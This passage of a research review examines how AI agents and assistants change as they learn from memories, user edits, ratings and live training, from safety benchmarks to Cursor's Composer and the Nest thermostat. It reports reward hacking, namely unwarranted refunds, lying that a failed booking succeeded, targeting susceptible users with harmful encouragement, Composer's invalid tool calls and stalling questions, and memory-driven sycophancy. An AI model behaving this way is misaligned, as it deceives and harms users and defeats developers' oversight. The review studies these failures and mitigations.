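| Weights | Trained on tasks it made up for itself | Every model tested this way became less safe | Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75% |
| Memory | Stored strategies from past coding tasks | Refusals of harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% | Refusals rose to 66.9% |
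| Tools | Took in programs from the internet | The best of six models refused only 7.28% of programs with hidden malicious code | That model's refusals rose to 69.0% |
| Workflow | Rearranged its steps to solve more coding problems | Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% | Refusals rose to 13.1% |

The agent in the memory test, built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B, fixed software bugs for three rounds and summarized the strategies that had worked. Shao and colleagues asked it to write harmful code before the bug fixing and again afterwards, with those strategies in its context. The share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6 percent to 20.6 percent. In the second test, it refused a little over half of the requests, and in the remaining quarter it neither refused nor succeeded. No one had changed its weights, and the strategies came from ordinary bug fixes.

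In the workflow test, safety fell because of a step that looked harmless. The improved workflow wrote three solutions and picked the best. When asked for malicious software, it tended to pick the most detailed solution. In one case, it chose code that communicated with an attacker's server over a version that only printed a message.

The evidence on tools is weaker. Besides testing agents with malicious downloads, Shao and colleagues tested whether agents write insecure tools for one job and reuse them in another where the flaw matters. Across eight models, the results were unsafe in an average of 65.5 percent of 25 cases. But models also write insecure code when they start from scratch, so this figure alone can't show that keeping the tools caused the harm. The download test can't show harm from learning either, because it measures how well an agent inspects unfamiliar code, without a prior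 period of learning that could have made the agent worse at it.

### Repeating whatever earned good ratings

An agent can also learn from its memory to seek good ratings in ways that harm the people it works for. This is a form of reward hacking, or scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose. It has also happened in a live product discussed later.

Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a history of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the past feedback favored reassurance and breathing exercises. The new patient had been shot, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still reassured him and suggested deep breathing.

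The study tested seven models. In more than 60 percent of cases, leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated behavior that had earned good ratings even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. GPT-5 did so least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often. No model gave an unsafe response without the histories, so the histories led models that could recognize the safe response to act otherwise.

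In another test, the agent ran on an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, and built its own history over 100 rounds of simulated customer service. The researchers gave it ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its safety stayed about the same until round 60, then suddenly collapsed. According to the records, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds bring high ratings.

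Ten questions are too few to measure the collapse precisely, but the example shows why a long good record may be weak protection. A manager who had checked the agent's decisions for 50 rounds and found nothing wrong would have had good reason to stop checking, and the agent started giving money away right after that.

### Tests on newer models

Zhao and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.2. The agents built up memories from only harmless web and household tasks, then received harmful requests. In one set of tests, which used fixed memories collected in advance, the agents became less safe in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark. The changes were usually much smaller than the fall from 99.4 to 54.4 percent, but chance is a poor explanation for such a consistent result.

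The researchers also checked whether longer inputs were simply distracting the agents. In a second set of tests, where agents kept adding to their memories as they worked, the researchers replaced the retrieved memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the agents carried out.

| Benchmark | Model | No memories | With memories | Extra text of the same length |
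|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web tasks | GPT-4o | 37.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 |
| Web tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 |
| Web tasks | DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.0 | 64.0 | 49.0 |
| Household tasks | GPT-4o | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Household tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| Household tasks | DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |

The extra text did little or nothing, so the content of the memories caused most of the harm. Zhao and colleagues think this is because memories of successful work cover only how to get things done. A note on how to light a stove is harmless in itself, but it contains nothing about when to refuse. The agents also became less safe as they retrieved more memories at once, and they showed no sign of recovering in runs of more than 800 steps.

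*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested the more recent models GPT 5.6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5. The agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user with 89 files of data such as emails, medical records and bank details. Each agent could change its operating instructions, its memory procedures or its tools, and the researchers compared it with a copy that couldn't change. On later tasks, the learning agents completed more work in all but one comparison. But they broke safety rules that the unchanging copies kept, for instance by giving someone access details the recipient didn't need.

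This shows that the problem still exists in 2026 models, but not how common it is. Das and colleagues used a program to rewrite the tasks until it found cases where the learning agent failed and the unchanging copy didn't, so the unchanging copies' perfect record is partly a result of that search. The program and the judges also ran on Kimi K2.5, one of the models tested.

### What planted memories and simulated users leave out

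The 40 cases show what a model does when its history rewards bad behavior. Because the researchers wrote those histories, the cases don't show how often real customers would produce similar ones.

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of how much harm comes from planted memories and how much from continued learning. The researchers filled agents' memories with a mix of sound and misleading entries, then asked three rounds of related questions and stored each answer as a new memory. On questions asking for advice, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 88.9 percent of the time in the first round and 91.7 percent in the third, so the planted entries had done almost all the damage before the agent learned anything further. When the agent had to use tools, the rate rose more, from 81.9 to 91.6 percent.

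Xie and colleagues also had a language model play a user who praised risky shortcuts and complained about careful answers. With this feedback, DeepSeek V3.2's rate of unsafe tool use rose from 73.5 to 94.0 percent over the three rounds, compared with 75.9 to 84.3 percent without it. However, the simulated user was biased by design. Some real customers would approve of the shortcuts, but others would complain when they went wrong, and a business's accountant might notice the refunds.

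Simulated users also never get to know the agent, so none of these tests can show whether a person would notice it changing. A programmer working with the coding agent that lost nearly half its refusals probably wouldn't. If she only asks for bug fixes, she never sees how it responds to harmful requests, so she would notice that it had become better at fixing bugs but not that it refused less often.

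### Attempts to prevent the damage

Shao and colleagues' simplest remedy for memory was to tell the agents to treat stored experiences as references and decide independently. This instruction restored about 28 percent of the coding agent's lost refusals. In the 40 cases, it cut unsafe responses from an average of 71.8 percent to 51.4 percent. The agents still did far worse than they had without memory.

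Another approach is to store examples of refusals. When Zhao and colleagues did this, the agents carried out fewer harmful requests but also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they had started refusing those too. For a human teammate, this could be worse than no learning at all, since the agent would refuse work the teammate had come to rely on it for.

Xie and colleagues gave agents a tool for correcting their own memories. With it, one large Qwen model's unsafe answers to the advice questions fell from 76.9 to 20.4 percent in the first round, while safety instructions alone reduced them only to 49.1 percent. But when the same model had to use tools, the correction tool reduced unsafe behavior only from 77.1 to 69.5 percent. Das and colleagues suggest monitoring the agent's written reasoning, and report that this can reduce unsafe behavior with few false alarms.

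Developers can also test each lesson before the agent keeps it. The code-repair agent with separate memories ran programs to check proposed rules, and it accumulated 63 rules, none of which the researchers found harmful. Wang (2026) found in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* that an agent's improvements built on one another only when the learning process checked that the agent hadn't become worse at earlier tasks.

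Such checks protect only the abilities that the developer thinks to test. The strategies that weakened the coding agent's refusals came from successful bug fixes, so they might well have passed a test containing only bugs. To catch the problem, the developer would also need to test requests that the agent should refuse, and repeat those tests whenever its memory changes.

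## Simulated deployments of assistants that learn their user

An agent that learns to back up files can apply that lesson for any user. Language assistants also learn about particular people, and they usually store what they learn as text, such as "prefers bullet points" or "works night shifts". This text is a partner model that can include information the travel assistant's numbers could not, such as the employer's travel policy, but it can also be wrong in almost any way.

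Some of the stored text comes directly from what users say. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, describes two ways memories form. A user can ask the assistant to remember something, or the assistant can save a detail on its own because it may be useful later. An assistant can also infer preferences from a user's edits to its drafts, or condense past conversations into a short profile. Developers can instead train the model's weights on users' ratings, which produces no text for anyone to read.

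### From an edit to a preference

Edits are convenient evidence of what users want because people make them anyway. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that later studies have drawn on. The assistant writes a draft and the user edits it. If the user changes more than a set amount, a language model describes the preference that would best explain the changes, and the program stores this description with a record of the document. For the next document, the program finds the most similar past ones, combines the preferences stored with them and adds the result to the model's instructions.

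This approach reduced total editing by 31 percent for summaries and 73 percent for emails when GPT-4 played the user across 200 documents. The simulated user wanted different styles for different documents, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles and playful stories for news. On summaries, programs that learned one preference for all documents required 20 to 35 percent more editing than a program that learned nothing.

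Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tried simpler methods with real people. One example shows how an inference can go wrong. A participant had to prepare a summary about NotebookLM, a Google research tool, for an educational television show for young children. The summary was supposed to be exciting and fun, with simple words and an open question.

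GPT-4o's draft was full of release dates, subscription plans and types of user. The participant cut most of this and left two plain sentences about what the tool does. GPT-4o then compared the two versions and inferred 11 preferences, including brevity, simpler words, a factual tone, the present tense and no imagery.

The program could reasonably infer that the participant preferred brevity and simpler words, but not that she preferred writing without imagery, because its original draft had no imagery for her to remove. It was instructed to consider what she had left alone as well as what she had changed, so it recorded the lack of imagery as her taste.

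Suppose the next article is about Emojli, an emoji-only chat app that closed in 2015. A draft that followed the list might say (in an invented example), "Emojli is an app for chatting in emoji. Two YouTubers run it, and many people use it." This is short and simple, as the edit suggested, but it is dull, and the present tense makes it false. Another participant, writing for the same audience, lengthened a draft about Emojli, called the app "silly and fun", and added questions and 13 emoji.

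The first participant may have wanted something similar but lacked the patience to write it, since the researchers had asked people not to spend too long on each summary. One edit doesn't show whether someone got the draft she wanted or stopped when it was good enough. The program could ask her, or treat the dislike of imagery as a guess until she deletes some.

When GPT-4o played the user, both methods needed only one edit to beat a program that learned nothing. Most of the benefit disappeared when 30 people took GPT-4o's place. Showing the model earlier edits did not significantly improve its results across ten summaries. Keeping a running list of preferences did, but only eight people used that method, and they seem to have just deleted sentences. Gröner and Chiou concluded that neither method was worth the extra computing.

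The experiment excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished, because they rushed or left the first draft unchanged, and it used a model from 2024. It therefore provides little evidence about how well current assistants could learn from edits, but better evidence that simulated users make this learning look too easy. GPT-4o's edited summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's, and its style was more extreme and more consistent, which made it easier to learn.

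### Keeping up with someone who changes

A preference that was recorded correctly can still go out of date. *DynamicMem* (2026) tests this with invented users whose records cover 15 months and 16 applications. The users' personal details, habits and preferences change for reasons built into their stories, and the researchers check at intervals what five memory systems have recorded about them.

The systems' descriptions of users became steadily less accurate, especially for preferences the users had never stated. No system both kept the facts that stayed true and replaced those that changed, because whatever protected an old fact also tended to block its replacement. The travel assistant faced a similar trade-off in deciding whether one fast booking meant the user had a new goal.

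The best way to update also depended on the kind of fact. Revising an existing entry worked for habits and preferences, but details such as names had to be replaced outright. More than 93 percent of failures came from what the memory system supplied rather than from the model that used it. Yet the systems didn't get worse over time at tasks that relied on the profile. A user could therefore keep getting good service while the assistant's description of her became less accurate.

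*AlpsBench* (2026) uses real conversations between people and language models to score models separately on extracting, updating, retrieving and using personal information. Models had trouble picking up what people only implied, keeping up with changing preferences, and finding the right memory among many irrelevant ones. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of a companion agent, one participant noticed similar errors, complaining that the agent relied too heavily on an introductory session and treated occasional activities as habits.

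*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines why systems fail on four earlier benchmarks, including PersonaMem, a 2025 test of changing user profiles. In 47 to 66 percent of all cases, the system failed to retrieve the evidence it needed and gave a wrong answer. These benchmarks therefore mostly measure whether a system can find a memory, and reveal less about whether it uses the memory sensibly. Sensible use will matter more as retrieval improves, because a memory can mislead a model only if the system retrieves it.

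### When a memory should count

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or her interests. It can look like personalization because both fit the answer to the user, but her preferences should decide only what is up to her. Xiang and colleagues built their benchmark around this distinction. An assistant shouldn't say a city is a capital just because the user loves it, or leave required details out of a team report just because she likes concise writing. But if she asks for a film recommendation, it should use her tastes, including any changes to them.

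In a preliminary test, researchers placed a natural-sounding memory that pointed to a wrong answer before a factual question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1 to 40.2 percent, and its sycophancy rate rose from 24.3 to 52.3 percent. The researchers chose the memories to mislead, so these figures show how easily a memory can sway a model, but not how often memories do so in ordinary use.

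### Do profiles make assistants more agreeable?

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American college students asked a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini their everyday questions, averaging 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice. These were adapted from Reddit posts, and other Reddit users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong.

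The models answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation as context, or with a short memory profile summarizing that conversation. The changes in the table are regression estimates, in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with whole conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
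| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it came from. But the researchers paired the profile with an instruction to personalize, which may have caused much of the increase. Some of the effect also had nothing to do with the user, since unrelated conversations of the same length made Gemini 9 points more agreeable and Llama 15 points. Llama's figures are less reliable because it produced nonsense with many long contexts. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, did not become more agreeable on this test when given a profile.

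How accurately a model had inferred a student's personality made no significant difference to how much it agreed with her. Jain and colleagues also had two of the models explain policies on ten political topics, and asked the students how closely each explanation reflected their own views. Adding the conversation had no significant effect overall. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations were a quarter to half a point closer to her views, on a four-point scale, than when it had inferred nothing.

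### Memories that leave out the correction

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the problem to the software that extracts memories. The researchers, who work at the AI company Writer, simulated conversations in which a user expressed a scientific or medical misconception or defended a bad moral rule. A model later answered a related question after seeing either the whole conversation or the entries that one of three commercial memory products had extracted from it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any context.

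| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The other four models also became more sycophantic with memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6's sycophancy rate on moral questions rose from 1.6 percent with the conversation to 40.2 percent with Mem0.

The whole conversation includes the assistant's replies, but the extracted entries often keep the user's claim and drop the correction. With Mem0, the rate was nearly the same whether the assistant had supported the user's moral error (43.7 percent) or criticized it (42.1 percent). It fell to 6.9 percent when the user accepted the criticism and took back the claim.

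Asawa and colleagues likewise found that an agent's entire history was hard to beat as a memory for tasks. But keeping everything can also make a model less accurate. On the factual questions in *MemSyco-Bench*, the small model Qwen3-8B answered 49 percent correctly without memory and 31 percent with the full dialogue.

Memory had a far larger effect on moral questions than on scientific ones, perhaps because models defer more when a question looks like a matter of personal values. Such questions also make it hardest to tell whether a model that agrees with the user is making an error or respecting a legitimate preference. But these moral questions came from a collection that left out controversial norms, so deferring to the user was usually an error.

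Bensal and colleagues also replaced Mem0's entries with prose summaries of both sides of the conversation. This cut the rate on moral questions from 41.0 to 12.8 percent and slightly improved accuracy on a separate memory test. They expect the summaries to get worse as histories grow, because the summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old.

Models can be sycophantic even without memory. In *PersistBench* (2026), five models failed the sycophancy test about 30 percent of the time with memory switched off. Some of those failures may be judging errors, because the language model that judged the answers was given the user's stored beliefs even when the model being tested was not.

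### Training on what users like

User ratings are attractive training data because they are free for developers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulates what happens when some users give high ratings to harmful answers.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. They trained the model on these ratings, then repeated the cycle with the updated model. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, risky choices and politics.

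In the booking conversations, the tool failed with an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave worse ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by bringing up the weather.

For the conversations about personal problems, the researchers varied the share of susceptible users, who rewarded the model for encouraging things like drug use or violence. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. When only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even in versions that didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible, because it could identify them by other differences in the descriptions.

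The ratings rewarded this behavior because a model could please all users only by telling two groups apart. Encouragement would have earned bad ratings from 98 percent of users, while the other 2 percent would have given bad ratings if the model didn't encourage them.

This makes the damage hard to find. If 2 percent of conversations go wrong, someone who reads 50 at random has a 36 percent chance of seeing none of the bad ones. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with users of whom 2 percent were susceptible.

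Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up 75 percent of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer could easily think the problem was solved. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training often helped more, but no version of this filter worked reliably. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect.

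Williams and colleagues designed the feedback themselves, involved no real users, and acknowledged that the conversations about risky choices were unrealistic. Their results show that training can produce this kind of targeting, but not how often it would happen. Harmful behavior also increased in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights.

Later work found that a model can learn to seek high ratings without any change to its weights, as the simulated customer-service agent did when it began handing out refunds. OpenAI also had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that made the model too flattering. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyzes training on edits, which can show what a user wanted instead of the draft. But users have no reason to correct a false statement they believe, such as a claim that their flight is booked.

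### Does knowing someone better make a better partner?

Giving an assistant its user's style preferences usually reduces the editing its drafts need. When Gao and colleagues gave the program the simulated user's true preferences, summaries needed 86 percent less editing than with no learning, and emails 94 percent less.

But accurate knowledge of a person can also make an assistant worse. In *Recalling Too Well*, memory entries that correctly recorded the user's beliefs could still lead the model to a wrong answer. In the political explanations, the assistant mirrored the student's views more when it had a more accurate picture of her. The model trained on ratings could harm the susceptible 2 percent only because it could recognize them. Otherwise, the best way to earn high ratings would have been to give everyone sound advice.

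These partner models were arguably incomplete. Someone trying to quit smoking may be pleased to hear that one cigarette won't hurt, but she wants to quit, and a full model of her would include that. However, an assistant has to build its model from ratings, edits and remarks, and a rating mostly records how she felt at that moment. Even a complete model wouldn't be enough, because what the assistant does with its knowledge depends on what its training rewarded, and a thumbs up only roughly reflects what the person wants.

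Deferring to the user can also be right. In the simulations by Bensal and colleagues, when the user was right about a scientific question that the model had got wrong, the memory systems led the model to the correct answer 38 to 43 percent of the time. A programmer probably knows more than her agent about why her team made an odd design choice, so the agent should remember what she says about it, but it has less reason to defer to her on medicine.

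### Profiles that people can edit

One way to address these problems is to store the assistant's model of its user as plain text that the user can correct. ChatGPT's users can already review, change and delete its memories. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) argues that regulators should ensure these controls are easy to use and not hidden deep in a menu.

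With an editable profile, the participant who was writing for children could have deleted the supposed dislike of imagery in seconds, and the person whose companion agent mistook occasional activities for habits could have corrected that too. Such a profile also makes the assistant easier to understand, because users can see how its picture of them has changed.

To fix a bad answer, though, people need to know which entry caused it. A user interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) complained that the system showed what it had stored but not which memory it had used. Other users wanted to write the memories themselves, or to have them expire after a set time. Jain and colleagues suggest pinning the profile to the top of the chat and marking which details each response uses, but they didn't test this.

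The evidence that editing works is mostly indirect. Mem0's sycophancy fell sharply when simulated users took back a moral error, which suggests that an explicit correction can undo most of the harm. But those users corrected themselves during the conversation, before the software had extracted any memories. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) tested a related idea with 17 people, who did three tasks with an ordinary chatbot and with one that let them edit the earlier conversation. Fifteen of them worked in technology, and a short session can't show whether people would keep a profile accurate for months.

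People also won't correct mistakes they share. Someone who believes a medical myth will see that belief in her profile and leave it there, because it accurately records what she believes. The assistant has to treat the entry as her opinion, not as fact. When Bensal and colleagues added a warning that memories might be opinions or misconceptions, the rate on moral questions fell from 41.0 to 26.5 percent, while accuracy on the separate memory test dropped by one point.

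An editable profile also can't show what a model has learned from ratings, because that learning is stored in the model's weights. Even if one of the susceptible users simulated by Williams and colleagues had read and corrected every note about herself, the model would still have encouraged her.

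## Deployed systems: measured updates, interviews and an incident

Some companies already train their products on what real users do. The records of these products cover people whose work or comfort depends on the system, and simulated users are no substitute for them. But the records have larger gaps than those from an experiment, because the company decides what to measure and publish, and outside researchers often have to rely on what customers notice and remember.

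### Cursor Tab: when to show a suggestion

The company behind the code editor Cursor has trained two models on its users' reactions. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build on November 30, as Engadget reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The results below predate the new name.

The simpler model, Tab, tries to predict a programmer's next edit whenever she types a character or moves the cursor. If it is confident enough, it shows the edit, which she can accept with the Tab key. Wrong suggestions distract her, and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't know what she will do next, so Tab also has to learn when to show nothing.

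Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how reinforcement learning can teach this. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25 percent chance of accepting it. Tab gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that she accepts, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

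0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is above zero only when p is above 0.25. A suggestion with a 40 percent chance earns 0.15 on average, so Tab should show it. One with a 10 percent chance loses 0.15, so Tab does better by showing nothing. If Cursor set the rewards at 0.5 and −0.5 instead, the threshold would rise to 50 percent. The real reward is more complicated, because it also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can go on to suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

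During training, the model tries different actions partly at random, and Cursor uses the rewards to adjust its weights. The calculation is accurate only for reactions to the current model's suggestions. If last week's version mostly offered to rename variables and today's offers to add tests, last week's records are little help in predicting how programmers will react today. Cursor therefore has to put each version into use to collect the data for the next one, a process that takes 1.5 to 2 hours. It couldn't save up all the changes for a monthly release without making the training less accurate.

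The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both are relative changes measured under the same conditions, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was mostly fewer interruptions. For example, if the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would show 790 and users would accept about 303. Rejections would fall from 700 to 487.

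Tab may also have become more predictable in one respect, because the suggestions it shows are now more likely to be useful. The programmer can read a suggestion before accepting it, much as people in the toolbar experiment could see whether the button they needed was there. A change in Tab's behavior should therefore cause her little trouble, unless a suggestion looks right but is wrong.

### Composer: a new version every five hours

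Cursor's coding agent, Composer, can read files, run commands and edit many files in response to one request, so a programmer can't check its work at a glance. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding sessions, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent. The difficulty of simulating people also affected the earlier experiment that used GPT-4o in place of people editing drafts.

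Cursor therefore added training on live use. Software in the editor records how people respond to the current version of Composer, and Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. It uses the rewards to update all the model's weights, then tests whether the new version is significantly worse in any respect. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and repeats the cycle. Users get these versions through Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

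A cycle takes about five hours, so a programmer could get four new versions between one morning and the next. Each change is probably small, because one cycle adjusts the weights only slightly. Small changes may be easier to adapt to than one large change, but they are harder to notice. Jackson and colleagues don't report which effect is stronger.

The tests before release include CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), a typical task starts from a vague request of about 390 characters and needs changes to 181 lines of code. Other tests check how the model handles ambiguous requests, instructions and interruptions. Such tests can catch a version that has become worse overall, but a version with the same average score may fail at jobs its predecessor could do. The compatibility score measures this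 loss, and Jackson and colleagues do not report one.

They do report an A/B test, in which some users get one version of a product while others get another. It involved Composer 1.5.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The improvements in the first two measures are modest. If they are relative changes, and 80 percent of edits stayed in the code before, about 82 percent would stay afterwards. If 100 of every 1,000 replies drew a dissatisfied follow-up before, about 97 would afterwards. Jackson and colleagues give no starting values, sample sizes or margins of error.

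An A/B test can be strong evidence that an update caused a change, because the two groups use the product at the same time and should otherwise be alike if the company assigns users at random. It also measures real work. But Cursor chose the measures, ran the test and published the result itself, which weakens the evidence. The measures also resemble the reactions that Composer trains on, so a model could score better on them without becoming more useful.

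The three metrics don't measure whether programmers could still predict what Composer would do. The fall in dissatisfied follow-ups is some evidence against severe disruption, since someone surprised by a new kind of mistake would often complain. But a programmer who doesn't notice a mistake leaves it in the code, where it counts as a success. Players in the box game made the same error when they kept accepting labels that Marvin now got wrong. Cursor could test for this by keeping a random group of users on one version for a month while the others get updates. It could then ask both groups which jobs they would trust Composer to do unchecked and compare their answers with its actual results.

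### How Composer avoided bad scores

Cursor found two cases of reward hacking during live training. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward.

Suppose Composer would fail at a job nine times out of ten. Each time a genuine attempt fails, training makes another genuine attempt less likely. Since the probabilities of its possible actions add up to one, some other action has to become more likely, and nothing in the training data discourages broken calls. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the training data and treating them as failures.

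The second case was harder to recognize. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so it learned to respond to risky requests with clarifying questions. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalized it for asking too often. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend through its monitoring and changed the reward.

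Tab's reward also gives zero for making no suggestion, which is better than the average score for a doubtful one. This works for Tab because nobody has asked it for anything, and a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing. Someone who gives Composer a job needs it done, so an agent that avoids hard jobs is useless to her on the jobs where she most wants help.

Programmers must have used versions that had started to behave this way, because live training uses data only from versions in use. A programmer might reasonably have thought her requests were unclear and started writing longer ones. She would have adapted to a fault in the reward, and her habit would have become unnecessary once Cursor fixed it.

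Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with, because real users object when the work isn't done, while a simulated test only records a higher score. They add, correctly, that if the reward captures what users want, improving it must improve the model. But both of their cases happened because the reward did not capture what users want. They credit monitoring, not complaints, with revealing the problem in the second case. Users are also unlikely to object to behavior they enjoy, which was the difficulty with GPT-4o.

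### Later versions of Composer

Reward hacking also occurs in simulated training. While training Composer 2, Cursor saw the model start to write long reasoning in code comments, or stop using any tool except the terminal, and sometimes added rewards to correct such behavior. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes exercises in which the company deleted a feature from a program and asked the model to rebuild it. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a missing interface. Because the training was simulated, Cursor could find these cases with monitoring tools before they affected customers.

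With Composer 2.5, Cursor also introduced a way to correct individual mistakes. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one job, so a single call to a tool that doesn't exist barely affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and measures how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to match those probabilities at that point without the hint. Such a narrow correction might change the agent's other behavior less than a reward for the whole job would, which would help people who have learned its habits. Cursor doesn't report whether other behavior does change less.

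Cursor's product page for Composer 2.5 still described improved versions arriving several times a day. Outside coverage has compared agents on ability and price. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the fast version of Composer 2.5 cost an average of $0.44 a task, compared with $4.14 for Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. Such comparisons help a company choose an agent, but someone would have to follow programmers through several versions to learn whether they can keep up with the changes.

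Programmers can also lose a familiar model for reasons unrelated to training. OpenAI had planned to end Cursor's access to its models on November 12, 2026, but Engadget reports that OpenAI extended access that day without saying for how long.

### A thermostat that mistook a visit for a routine

The Nest Learning Thermostat, which went on sale in 2011, learned a heating and cooling schedule from the temperatures its users set. It took about a week to produce the schedule, then kept adjusting it as people changed the temperature. If its motion sensor detected nobody for about two hours, the thermostat switched to a setting meant to save energy in an empty house.

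Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people from 19 households that had bought a learning thermostat. In ten of the households, one person also kept a diary for three weeks, recording when people came and went, what they changed and how they reacted to the device. Most participants were satisfied overall, largely because the thermostat looked good and they could control it from a phone. Nine said it remembered their settings well enough, and many of them kept regular hours or steady temperatures, but eight said the learning did not work well.

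One man was pleased with his Nest thermostat in February 2012, but by August he was thinking of removing it. When his pregnant daughter visited, the family turned the temperature down because she disliked hot weather. The thermostat treated the lower setting as a new routine. "I can't train it to make different assumptions," he complained.

Like the travel assistant after a single fast booking, the thermostat couldn't tell an exception from a new goal. Yang and Newman heard complaints that no single learning speed would have resolved. Some people found the device too eager to learn, while another called it arrogant because it wouldn't stay at 75 degrees all evening after being told to.

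The thermostat also lacked information it needed. It learned from temperature changes and when people made them, but had no way to record that a guest was staying or that someone was ill. More data of the same kind would not have helped, just as ten more cheap bookings couldn't reveal an employer's travel policy. Yang and Newman doubted that extra sensors would fully solve the problem, because some events are too rare to form a pattern and some human behavior is unpredictable.

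### What users thought the thermostat was learning

Users also misunderstood the Nest. One participant couldn't tell whether his had finished learning. Another wondered whether changing the temperature every hour would interfere with its learning, and how it handled adjustments by the two people he lived with. The device didn't explain its behavior, so they had little basis for understanding how it worked.

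Some of them acted on guesses. One man was working at home when he found the house at about 80 degrees, because the thermostat had registered it as empty. He turned off the feature that detects whether anyone is home, but wasn't sure this would work, so he walked past the device once an hour for the next six hours to make sure it detected him. A week later, he discovered that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house, but he left the feature off because he no longer trusted it.

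Another man thought he had discouraged the feature by telling the device too often that he was home. Months later, he decided that the device was in a bad place to detect movement. A third blamed himself when the thermostat seemed to stop learning after he deleted some temporary settings from the schedule.

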